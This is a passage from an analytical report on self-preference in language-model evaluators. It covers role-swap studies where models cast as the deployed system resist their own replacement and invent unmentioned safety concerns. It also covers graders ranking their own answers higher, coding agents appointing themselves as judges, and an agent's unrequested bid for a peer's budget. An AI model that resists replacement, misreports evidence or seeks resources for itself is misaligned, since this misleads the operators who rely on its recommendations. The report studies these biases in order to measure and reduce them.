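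Noticing the conflict did not guarantee a fair answer either. The researchers searched the outputs for phrases such as "conflict of interest" and "self-interest", which appeared in 42.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's outputs, with an SPR of 12.7%, and in 10.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, with an SPR of 51.1%. An evaluator's disclosure of a conflict is welcome, but it is weak evidence that the recommendation is sound.

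### The neutral control

A reversal shows that the role affects the recommendation, but not which of the two answers is biased. Migliarini and colleagues therefore added a neutral arbiter role, in which the model evaluates two other systems as an outsider. When the gap between the two systems was small, the arbiter often preferred to keep the deployed one, presumably because switching has drawbacks. Some of what looks like self-preservation in the deployed role is therefore ordinary caution. When the gap was larger, the arbiter recommended the candidate, while strongly biased models in the deployed role still recommended keeping themselves.

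In one scenario, the candidate led the deployed system by an average of almost five points. gpt-oss-20b recommended the upgrade when it was cast as the arbiter or as the candidate. When it was cast as the deployed system, it recommended keeping itself. It argued that the candidate might not fit the company's safety and audit arrangements, although nobody had mentioned any.

The researchers scored agreement with the arbiter from −1 (never) through 0 (half the time) to +1 (always). Qwen3-30B Instruct scored +0.73 as the candidate (matching the arbiter in about 87% of scenarios) and −0.36 as the deployed system (about 32%). They conclude that most of the inconsistency comes from the model resisting replacement when it is the deployed system. This is true of the answers, but it doesn't show that the model is less biased as the candidate. The candidate always had the better average score, so a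 candidate that argued for itself regardless of the evidence would still have agreed with a fair judge most of the time.

### Did the roles invite advocacy?

The models may have been playing the part they were given, as a job applicant does when making the best case for being hired, and that would not be evidence of bias. Some of the prompts encourage it. One tells the deployed system that leadership may retire it and asks, "Should we fight to retain it?" Another asks whether the organisation should protect the system and refuse the transition. Some role descriptions also require the model to speak as the system.

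Migliarini and colleagues tried adding a sentence to the instructions of two Qwen3-30B models, one that answers directly (Instruct) and one that reasons first (Thinking):

| Added instruction | SPR, Instruct | SPR, Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| Be honest, helpful and harmless | 77.4% | 35.3% |
| We will also ask your competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
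| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility before your personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The Thinking model's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs, so only its largest changes are informative. For the Instruct model, adding one sentence about the company's interests lowered the self-preservation rate by 28 points, which suggests that much of the self-preservation came from how the model interpreted its instructions. But the rate was still 32.1% when the instructions told it to accept replacement. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test. It tells models to be "neutral and unbiased", assuming that this should reduce or eliminate bias that is only role-playing.

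Advocacy also doesn't excuse everything the models did, because an advocate may stress the favourable facts in the file, but these models added facts that weren't there. Whether the prompt caused the advocacy matters for choosing a remedy, since an operator can rewrite the prompt. It matters less for deciding whether to trust the report, because if Agent C's assigned role also made it an advocate, the operator still received advocacy labelled as analysis.

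The lower rate for a "fine-tuned version" suggests that some models resist less when the successor counts as a continuation of themselves. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained models on statements about what "I" refers to, without including any preferences. Models trained to identify with their parameters approved handing their work to an identical copy 74% of the time and to an unrelated system 18% of the time. Before this training, the same models approved the identical copy 47% of the time and the unrelated system 58% of the time. So continuity does not raise approval in every model, and its effect may depend on what the model has learned to treat as itself.

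Migliarini and colleagues also used real models' published test results and let each model answer under its own name. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although the researchers considered Claude's results stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5.1 accepted GPT-5.2 in 68% of trials and accepted outside challengers less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, at rates from 51% to 100%, including GPT-5, which scored lower on a test of graduate-level science. These results are less conclusive than those of the role swap, because staying with the same vendor can be cheaper, so a preference for the family successor may be partly sound, and because the models had information about these products that was not in the prompts.

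### How much of the reversal is noise?

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some reversals will occur without any bias. Suppose an unbiased but erratic evaluator keeps the deployed system with probability *p*, whatever its role. The chance that it backs itself in both roles is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 25%. Unbiased noise of this kind can't produce an SPR above 25% except by luck in a small sample. A rate below 25% could reflect noise, bias or both.

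A model's confusion about its role can also lower the rate. Migliarini and colleagues found that some small models did not interpret "your system" as referring to themselves and judged the case as outsiders. The researchers left these models out of their main results.

The self-deprecating reversals help to separate bias from noise, because an unbiased erratic evaluator produces them just as often, again with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Subtracting one from the other cancels the noise on average. If an evaluator favours itself in both roles in 40 of 100 cases and denies itself in 5, the net figure is 35 points. The McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, checks whether such an imbalance could be chance. It ignores the 55 consistent cases and gives

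χ² = (40 − 5)² / (40 + 5) = 1,225 / 45 ≈ 27.2.

A test value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 27.2 less than once in a million. If the evaluator had denied itself in 38 cases instead of 5, the SPR would still be 40%, but the net figure would be 2 points and the test value would be 0.05. That evaluator would be unreliable, but there would be no evidence that it favours itself.

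The test assumes that the cases are independent, so 100 rewordings of one dossier don't count as 100 cases. Repeating unchanged prompts is also useful. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, changes one field of a respondent's profile at a time and uses repeated runs to estimate how much the answers vary when the profile stays the same. An effect no larger than that variation can't be attributed to the changed field.

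### A role swap for budgets

The following design is this report's own adaptation of the role swap to budgets. Migliarini and colleagues did not propose or run it, and its figures are invented.

The operator prepares a dossier on two functions, analysis and trading, with the same kind of evidence about each: what it cost, what it produced, and what its latest sessions added. A model then divides 100 units between them in each of three roles (analyst, trader and neutral arbiter). Only the sentence assigning the role changes. The model is always asked which division would do the most for the operator, and nothing in the question invites it to defend anyone.

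The test should present the two functions in both orders, in case the model prefers whichever comes first. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) does this when testing whether models favour items from particular sources. It presents each pair of items four times, with the real and the swapped source labels, each in both orders. In the budget test, three roles and two orders make six prompts per dossier. With 50 dossiers and five runs of each prompt, the operator would collect 1,500 answers.

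Suppose the average results are these:

| Role of the evaluator | Units for analysis | Units for trading | Excess for its own function over the arbiter's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 70 | 30 | 25 |
| Trader | 30 | 70 | 15 |
| Neutral arbiter | 45 | 55 | – |

On the same evidence, the model gives analysis 25 points more when it is cast as the analyst than when it is cast as an arbiter with no stake. Measured against this arbiter, the analyst favours itself. When the model is cast as the trader, it gives analysis less than the arbiter would, but the difference is smaller. Averaging the analyst's and trader's answers therefore still gives analysis 50 units, 5 more than the arbiter would, so hearing both sides doesn't necessarily cancel the bias.

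One dossier would not be enough. If a model's answers to the same prompt typically vary by 15 units either way, the difference between two single answers varies by about 21, so a gap of 25 could easily arise by chance. If the operator instead computes the gap for each of the 50 dossiers, and the gaps average 25 with a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 20/√50, or about 2.8. That puts the true average between about 19 and 31.

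The excess doesn't show that 45 units is the right amount for analysis. The same model produced all three answers, so the comparison can't detect whether it overrates written analysis in every role. It would help to use a different model or a person as the arbiter, and to find out what extra sessions produce. We also don't know how much the excess harms the operator. Moving 25 units does little harm if both functions would use them about equally well, but much more if one of them has no useful work left.

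The excess also does not reveal a motive. The analyst might be seeking tokens for itself, or it might just favor analysis as a function. To separate these, a further condition could fix the analyst's own budget and ask it to divide the 100 units between a second analyst and the trader. If the excess remained, seeking tokens for itself could not fully explain it.

The result could also differ in a live system, because the dossier is designed to remove the analyst's better knowledge of its own work. If the excess appeared when the analyst worked from its own records but not when it worked from the dossier, unequal knowledge would be the likely cause, as Vibe Agent Making supposes.

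## What models do when one of the options is their own

Researchers have had language models hand out grades, jobs, software contracts, calls and sets of goods when one of the options was the model itself or something tied to it. None of these experiments reproduces the unrequested bid for a peer's budget that Vibe Agent Making reports of Agent C, because in each one the researcher asks the model who should get what. Most of them measure self-preference, a model's tendency to rate an option higher, or choose it more often, because it is the model's own or carries its label.

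### Grades for its own answers

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits Panickssery, Bowman and Feng with showing in 2024 that language models acting as graders can recognise their own answers and tend to choose them. That alone doesn't establish bias, since a strong model's answer may well be the best one.

Yang and colleagues therefore compared answers of about equal quality. Twenty models each answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated answers as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. The researchers counted a win for a model's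 own answer only if the model picked it both times.

For a baseline, they took pairs of equally good answers by two other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and recorded how often the model picked the target both times. The bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is the share of comparisons in which the model picked its own answer both times, and ρ₀ is the share in which it picked the target both times. Five of the 20 results show the range:

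| Model | Own answer, ρ | Baseline, ρ₀ | Bias, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero.

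Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a model that always keeps its choice when the order changes will pick the target half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's baseline of 42.2% therefore means that it kept its choice on about 84% of pairs. If it was equally consistent when one of the answers was its own, it preferred the other model's answer in about 65% of comparisons and its own in 19%. The small Llama model changed its choice almost every time the order changed, so its score near zero reflects an inability to judge rather than impartiality.

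As Yang and colleagues define the baseline, subtracting it can't remove the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although they present it as a way to do so. A model that prefers long answers will pick the target when it is the longer answer and reject it when it is the shorter one, so the preference cancels out of the baseline. It doesn't cancel out of the model's comparisons with its own work, so a model that prefers long answers and writes them will still appear to favour itself. The measure also depends on how well the two scoring models judge equal quality, although human experts agreed with their judgements on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

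Six models could tell a clearly better answer from a worse one at least 80% of the time but still favoured their own answers by more than eight points. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was about as skilled and nearly neutral, so an operator has to test for bias separately from grading skill.

The researchers also tried a remedy on four of the most biased models. They asked each model which answer was better on each of five qualities, such as relevance and accuracy, and took the majority result instead of asking for an overall verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but LongCat-Flash-Chat improved by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average. Having the models explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

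Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with the quality problem in another way and used newer models. They had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the seven other models − rank from the model that wrote it.

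Everyone ranks the same answer, so a model gets no bias score merely for writing well. All eight models placed their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The average ranks in this table follow from the study's published figures:

| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other seven | Bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
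| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol usually ranked its own answer first or second, while the other models tended to rank it fourth or fifth. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate but is almost as large as the measure allows, because the other models already ranked its answers second on average and it could not rank them higher than first.

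The two Qwen models show why counting wins would be misleading. They ranked their own answers near the bottom, but slightly higher than the other evaluators ranked them.

Scores can also hide the bias by making a model seem to underrate its own answers. Each model also scored the answers on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other models gave them. Yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing answers, presumably because it marked those down even more.

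The panel of other models is not neutral, because each model ranks its own answers higher and so pushes the others down. If self-preference were the only bias, the average against a neutral panel would be about 1.07 places instead of 1.22. Ansari and colleagues have not finished having doctors review the answers, so it is unclear whose rankings are closest to expert opinion. In a second experiment with 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

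These results don't necessarily contradict those of Yang and colleagues, who used different models, questions and baselines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against itself in both their study and the role-swap experiment on replacing AI systems. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, favoured its own medical answers. An operator who has found that one model doesn't favour itself should test again after an upgrade.

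### Names and assigned identities

The graders in these two studies did not see who wrote each answer. Other experiments attach a model's name to something it did not make.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* began with a word-association task. Researchers gave a model a list of positive and negative words and two model names, its own and a rival's, and asked it to put one of the names beside each word. In their public chat interfaces, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 put their own name with the positive words and the rival's with the negative ones 87% to 98% of the time. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

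The preference disappeared when the researchers repeated the task with GPT-4o through its API, the interface that other programs use to call a model. It scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. This is probably because the chat version receives hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT, and the API version doesn't. Without such instructions, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself. It answered "Claude 2.0" when asked which version of Claude it was.

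This allowed the researchers to assign identities. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini 94% of the time and over Claude 91% of the time. When told it was the rival, it favoured GPT less than 1% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also followed its assigned identity, but less completely, as it still slightly favoured Gemini when told it was GPT. The effect even occurred with "Kingo", a model the researchers had made up. In this task at least, the models favoured whatever they had been led to regard as themselves.

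Because a word game has no consequences, the researchers also tested more realistic decisions. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job candidate who praised one model and dismissed another, security software that ran on one of the models, and the safety of a medical chatbot built on one of them. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity. The gaps were small. Average ratings ranged from about 3.6 to 5.9 points, and all but four gaps were below 0.3. The largest was 0.55 points, when GPT-4o, told that it was Gemini, rated a Gemini-powered medical chatbot above a GPT-powered one. Differences of this size could change the choice between two close candidates but would seldom overturn a clear lead.

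Anthropic has tested how its own models choose when one of the options is theirs, and published the results in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, repeated the test with a tool that automates such evaluations. One model invents the scenarios, plays them out with the model under test and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. In a typical scenario, the tested model has to pick the best of several research abstracts of similar quality, one of which is supposedly its own.

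The system card reports how much more often a model picks an option once the option is tied to its identity. Gupta and colleagues measured the share of conversations with clear self-preference, using three sets of 50 scenarios for each of four Claude models. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every variation of the test, but the order of the other three depended on how much the testing model reasoned.

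Anthropic's researchers used an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.1, to judge other Anthropic models, which is the same tie as in the company's automation index. They compared its scores with human ones on 40 transcripts covering various behaviours and found a correlation of 0.86. Conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to realise it was being tested tended to show less self-preference. When the researchers removed these and other unsuitable conversations, the measured rate of self-preference rose slightly.

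More reasoning reduced self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. The model noticed the conflict of interest more often and declined to judge its own option, but it did not get better at choosing evenly between the options. This helps an operator who wants a warning, but still leaves them without a verdict. The need to notice a conflict may explain why reasoning did not reliably help the graders in the study by Yang and colleagues, where the answers carried no names and the models could not see a conflict.

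Gupta and colleagues also found self-preference by accident. To check whether their tool could detect odd behaviour, they gave Claude models hidden instructions to act in ten peculiar ways and compared them with the same models without the instructions. The tool could tell the two versions apart in nine of the ten cases. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one told to. This is somewhat closer to the unprompted behaviour reported of Agent C, although the testing model was trying to draw the behaviour out.

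A name has much less effect when the model has real work to assess. Ansari and colleagues repeated their medical rankings on 200 questions with each answer's author named, and the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Most of the bias in those rankings must therefore come from something in the answers, perhaps their style. The name had its greatest effect in the word game, where the model had almost nothing else to go on. If this pattern holds for budgets, an evaluator's label will matter most when there is little evidence about each function.

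### Jobs and software purchases

Choosing a model for a role directly affects which model gets used, while a grade has no effect by itself. The Free Systems essay *The Quiet Bundling* grew out of its authors' use of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, to build a "council" of five AI models for a university class. Claude Code kept making Claude the chairman. Curious about this, they ran about 3,600 trials with two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent tool.

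In the first experiment, each agent graded 25 pieces of code that the researchers had randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. Claude rated code with either AI label about equally, Codex slightly preferred code with its own label, and both gave the highest ratings to code they believed a person had written. The researchers saw no meaningful favouritism by either agent towards its own company.

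The agents behaved differently when they had to choose a supplier. In the second experiment, each had to add an AI feature to 25 unfinished programs, which meant choosing which company's paid models the programs would call. Given a free choice, Claude picked Anthropic more than 80% of the time, and Codex almost always picked OpenAI. When the researchers then described the rival's product as faster and better documented, Codex mostly switched to the rival, but Claude still chose Anthropic in 88% of runs.

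In the third experiment, the agents designed evaluation systems for 30 high-stakes situations, such as certifying an election or arbitrating a contract, and chose which model would act as judge. Without a list of candidates, Codex and Claude both almost always appointed their own model. With a list, Codex sometimes chose another model, and it followed a recommendation to appoint its rival. Claude appointed itself in 92% of runs even when the instructions recommended its rival.

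The same Claude model behaved very differently through the plain API. It appointed itself in only 7% of runs when the researchers recommended a rival, well below the 25% expected from random choice among four candidates. It chose Anthropic as the supplier in 22% of runs, and in 16% when the researchers described the rival as better. The strong self-preference therefore came from the combination of model and coding tool, so testing the model alone would have missed it.

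The essay attributes this to the tool's standing instructions. Claude Code comes with a list of "skills", including one for writing programs that use Anthropic's models. In one reasoning transcript, Claude cited this skill as a reason to choose Anthropic, although the skill's description contains no such instruction. The explanation is plausible for the choice of supplier but weaker for the appointments, because the researchers found no similar transcript there and switching to the API removed the whole tool at once. Removing only that skill would be a better test.

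Claude's refusal to switch is also partly defensible. In the same transcript, it said the benchmark figures seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI, and it was right, since the researchers had invented them. But that suspicion can't explain why Claude chose Anthropic so often before anyone had praised OpenAI.

These appointments resemble Agent C's recommendation more closely than the grades do, because a permanent judge keeps receiving calls. They also show why an operator shouldn't be satisfied when a model declines to judge its own work. In half of the scenarios, the agent had to assign a judge to each of four models' answers. A model could assign its own answer to another judge and still appoint itself to grade all three rivals.

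### Calls and goods

An informal test from 2025 came closer to dividing a budget. Each of six Claude models, the newest of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided how to split ten calls between itself and GPT-4o. Each call meant answering one question on a topic such as quantum mechanics, Buddhism or lucid dreaming. The prompt included the program's full code, which showed that the calls would really take place. Each model made the choice 25 times for each of six topics.

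Claude 3.6 Sonnet usually kept most of the ten calls, and always did so for Buddhism and for "recursive awareness", the ability to reflect on one's own awareness. Claude 3 Sonnet split the calls evenly almost every time. Claude 3 Opus sometimes gave all of them to GPT-4o and sometimes refused to give any to either model.

The test was meant to find out which topics the models preferred. It can't establish self-favouring, because the prompt told the models that nobody would keep or use the answers. No division was therefore better for the operator than any other, and a neutral arbiter would have had nothing to base a decision on. In their explanations, some models admitted to curiosity about their own answers, but more often the models claimed that their training made their answers more useful, even though nobody was going to use them. Agent C's appeal to "higher ROI per token" similarly presented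 a claim on resources as a benefit to someone else.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, ran a more controlled test of whether having a share in the outcome changes a model's decision. They asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest way to divide several items among three people. Each person valued the items differently, and their payoff was the total value they placed on the items they received. The models first decided as outsiders. Hosseini and Khanna then repeated two of the problems with the model as the second or third person. Each model answered every version 100 times.

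The table gives the payoff of that person under the model's most common answer, first when the model was an outsider and then when the payoff was its own:

| Model | Problem 1, second person | Problem 1, third person | Problem 2, second person | Problem 2, third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
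| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |

The model's payoff rose in five cases, fell in four and stayed the same in seven. Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly doubled its payoff in one position and gave up almost half in another. A self-interested model would not behave like this, and neither would a fair one, since the fairest division doesn't depend on who is making it. In the original experiment with people, participants' answers did not differ significantly when they were one of the recipients.

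Some of these changes are probably noise. The most common answer sometimes accounted for less than a third of a model's responses, so a modest shift could change which answer was most common. The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. In the first problem, listing the people in a different order cut the frequency of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's usual answer by 73 percentage points.

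The test still weakens the idea that a model will favour itself whenever it stands to gain. The model had a personal share in this test, yet the effect went in both directions. The coding agents chose their own company's products in most runs, although they gained nothing by it. An evaluator's choice may therefore depend less on what it receives than on its instructions and surroundings. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks were so different. Hosseini and Khanna explicitly asked for the fairest division, while the coding agents mostly had to finish a job.

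### From answering to asking

In these experiments, models favoured their own text, name, company or share of some goods, whereas Agent C argued for its function. If the same model runs both the analyst and the trader, a preference for that model gives the analyst no reason to increase one's budget rather than the other's.

Even a high rate of self-preference doesn't tell an operator how often to expect an unrequested bid. An evaluator makes one only if it brings up the use of resources without being asked and then favours itself, so

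rate of unrequested bids = share of reports that raise the subject × share of those reports that favour their author.

All of these experiments ask the question directly, which sets the first factor, how often the evaluator raises the subject, to 100%. If an evaluator raised the subject in 4% of its reports and favoured itself in 90% of those, the operator would see a recommendation that favours the evaluator in 3.6% of reports. A researcher could measure the first factor by asking only for a diagnosis, leaving a note about the shared budget among the files, and counting how many reports give advice on the budget anyway.

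The experiments are more informative about the second factor, because several of them changed one condition and measured the difference:

| Change | Effect on self-preference | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model which model it is | Raised it sharply | GPT-4o went from about 50% to more than 90% in the word task of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* |
| Telling the model that it is a rival | Moved the preference to the rival, in most cases | GPT-4o favoured GPT less than 1% of the time in the same task |
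| Running the model in its maker's coding tool instead of the plain API | Raised it sharply | Claude Opus 4.6 appointed itself in 92% of runs instead of 7% in *The Quiet Bundling* |
| Recommending a rival | Depended on the agent | Codex mostly complied and Claude Code mostly did not, also in *The Quiet Bundling* |
| Showing who wrote each answer | Lowered it slightly | The average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places in the rankings by Ansari and colleagues |
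| Removing the list of grading criteria | Made little difference | The average bias was 1.26 places without the criteria and 1.22 with them, according to Ansari and colleagues |
| Asking for a separate choice on each quality | Lowered it | The bias of four models fell by 31.5% on average in the test by Yang and colleagues |
| More reasoning | Mixed | Claude Sonnet 4 declined to judge its own option more often, as Gupta and colleagues found, but explaining first did not reliably help the graders tested by Yang and colleagues |
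| A longer conversation | Tended to lower it | Models had a chance to take back a biased first answer, according to Gupta and colleagues |
| Giving the model a share of the goods | Mixed | The model's payoff rose in five cases, fell in four and did not change in seven in the test by Hosseini and Khanna |

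## Why an evaluator favours its own function

An evaluator might favour its own function because it knows that function best, because it argues for whatever role the operator has assigned it, because it copies the way people lobby for their departments, or because extra tokens would help with almost any goal. More than one of these causes may apply to the same agent, and they need different remedies. For example, fuller records about the peer won't help much if the assigned role is the cause. The evidence again comes from related choices, not from unrequested bids like Agent C's.

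### Unequal information

Vibe Agent Making argues that an evaluator's better knowledge of itself than of other agents is enough to make it favour its own function. It uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase "what you see is all there is" for the habit of building the best story from the information at hand without asking what is missing. According to the paper, Agent C had only logs and profit figures for the trader.

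A simple model can test this claim. Suppose that the value of extra tokens to any function averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator doesn't see the true values. It sees a noisy signal for each function, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for its own function and 20 for the peer's. The standard statistical rule for combining a signal with a prior average gives

estimate = 50 + *w* × (signal − 50), where *w* = 100 / (100 + noise²).

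The weight *w* is 0.96 for the evaluator's own function and 0.2 for the peer's. The evaluator's estimate for its own function therefore stays close to its own records, while its estimate for the peer stays close to the average.

| Both signals read | Estimate for itself | Estimate for the peer | Better use of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 59.6 | 52.0 | Evaluator |
| 45 | 45.2 | 49.0 | Peer |

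An evaluator gives more weight to both good and bad news about its own function. If the true values of both functions follow the same distribution, it will rank its own first in half of all cases, as a fair judge would. The essay's law is therefore wrong as stated, and something else must make the evaluator favour its own function.

Caution about uncertainty would lead the evaluator to favour itself. After seeing the signals, it is still much less certain about the peer than about itself, with a remaining variance of 80 for the peer and about 3.8 for itself. Suppose it subtracts 0.1 times the variance from each estimate. When both signals read 45, its own score is about 44.8 and the peer's is 41, so it recommends itself despite its poor record. It would rank itself first about 76% of the time.

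Selective records would also lead an evaluator to favour its own function. Suppose that both functions' records make them look 5 points better than they are, perhaps because nobody logs abandoned work, and the evaluator doesn't correct for this. Because it gives its own records more weight, its estimate for itself rises by 4.8 points and its estimate for the peer by only 1. It would then rank itself first about 64% of the time. This is probably the best version of the essay's argument, since it assumes no preference for oneself and no unusual dishonesty.

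An evaluator that chooses its own measure has a further advantage. If its scores on three measures vary independently, each with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the highest of the three will average about 58.5. Agent C had this advantage in the dialogue.

If unequal information causes the bias, it should disappear when the evaluator gets equally detailed evidence about both functions, including their failures. If the peer's records are fuller, any advantage should shift to the peer. The remedy is to have someone other than the evaluator assemble a common file on both functions. There is little evidence that language models behave this way, and the essay relies mainly on an experiment with people.

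### Valuing a company from opposite sides

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, put 112 people in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four read the same information about a company. The buyer and seller wrote down valuations, and their agents endorsed these or suggested changes. Each agent then gave the experimenter a private valuation. The agents were told to be as impartial as possible and offered an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation.

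The experts valued the company at $14 million. In private, the sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Vibe Agent Making reports these figures correctly, but it describes all 112 participants as agents, when only 56 were (28 on each side).

The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 in future business from the client. Pay made no significant difference to the private valuations, and the fixed-fee agents were biased too. But with only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

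The essay's figures on confidence come from a later experiment with another 112 people, in which every agent received a fixed fee. The sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents could bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, and 57% did, although only 25% were that close. Moore and colleagues found these people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, and their average age was 22, although the essay calls them "professionals".

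In a separate test, the researchers showed professional auditors from a large accounting firm five cases in which a company had proposed doubtful accounting. The auditors approved it 29% of the time when told that the company had hired them and 21% when told that they worked for an outside investor. Being told who had hired them was enough to produce this modest effect.

Vibe Agent Making concludes that the bias in the valuation experiment "wasn't motivational. It was informational", because people know more about the position they occupy. That explanation is hard to accept, since both sides had the same packet of information. The agents saw their own client's valuation before writing theirs, which could have influenced them, but the gap between the two sides remained significant after the researchers allowed for this.

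Moore and colleagues put more weight on the agents' accountability to a client with a known preference. They also suggest that people who read evidence from one side later recall that side's arguments more easily. The role would be causing this difference, though one could call it informational because it concerns what comes to mind. Giving both agents the same documents didn't prevent it. The fixed-fee agents also weren't favouring themselves, since they gained nothing from a better price for the client.

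The agents knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) had already argued that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them. If an AI evaluator is similar, its assurance that it has allowed for its own bias is weak evidence that it has.

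### An assigned role or identity

A language model continues a text with words that fit what came before. If its instructions describe it as the analysis agent, text in favour of analysis is a likely continuation, whether or not the model has a goal of getting more tokens. Further training to follow instructions can strengthen this tendency, because it rewards the model for staying in the role the user has set.

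A session can also reproduce something like the selective recall of the human agents. What an agent has already written usually stays in its working text and influences what it writes next. An analyst that has spent an hour explaining why its findings matter already has many arguments for analysis in its text when it reaches the budget. This mechanism is a guess, but an operator can test it by asking a fresh session the budget question.

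Of the four explanations, this one has the best evidence. In the role swap on replacing AI systems, most of the models often backed whichever system they were cast as. In the word-association tests, models favoured the name they were assigned, even when it was false, and also favoured things connected with that name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when told it was Gemini. The assigned identity also shifted its ratings of the companies' chief executives, but less strongly. An evaluator cast as an analyst might favour whatever it associates with analysis, such as a knowledge base.

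The explanation doesn't account for why the role affects some models much more than others, or why Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often argued against the system it had been cast as. It also doesn't explain why Agent C raised the budget at all, since an analyst can stay in its role by analysing trades.

If the assigned role causes the preference, a model given the other role and identical evidence should favour the other function, and the preference should fade when the model judges as an outsider. The model should still favour its own function when the tokens would go to another agent with that function. The remedy is to ask about the budget without assigning the model either function, preferably in a new session with the agents' names removed.

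Adding a warning to the existing instructions is less dependable. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2025) tested this against sycophancy by giving each of 12 models a warning that targeted the particular mistakes it had made. Six models then did worse, and Gemma 2 27B's score fell from 93% to 61%. An operator who adds "be impartial" to a prompt should check what effect the instruction has.

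### Habits learned from human writing

Models learn from text whose authors often stood to gain from what they recommended. Department heads write budget requests, consultants propose follow-up work, and researchers end papers by calling for more research. A model that has learned this pattern may end its own report by recommending more of its own work.

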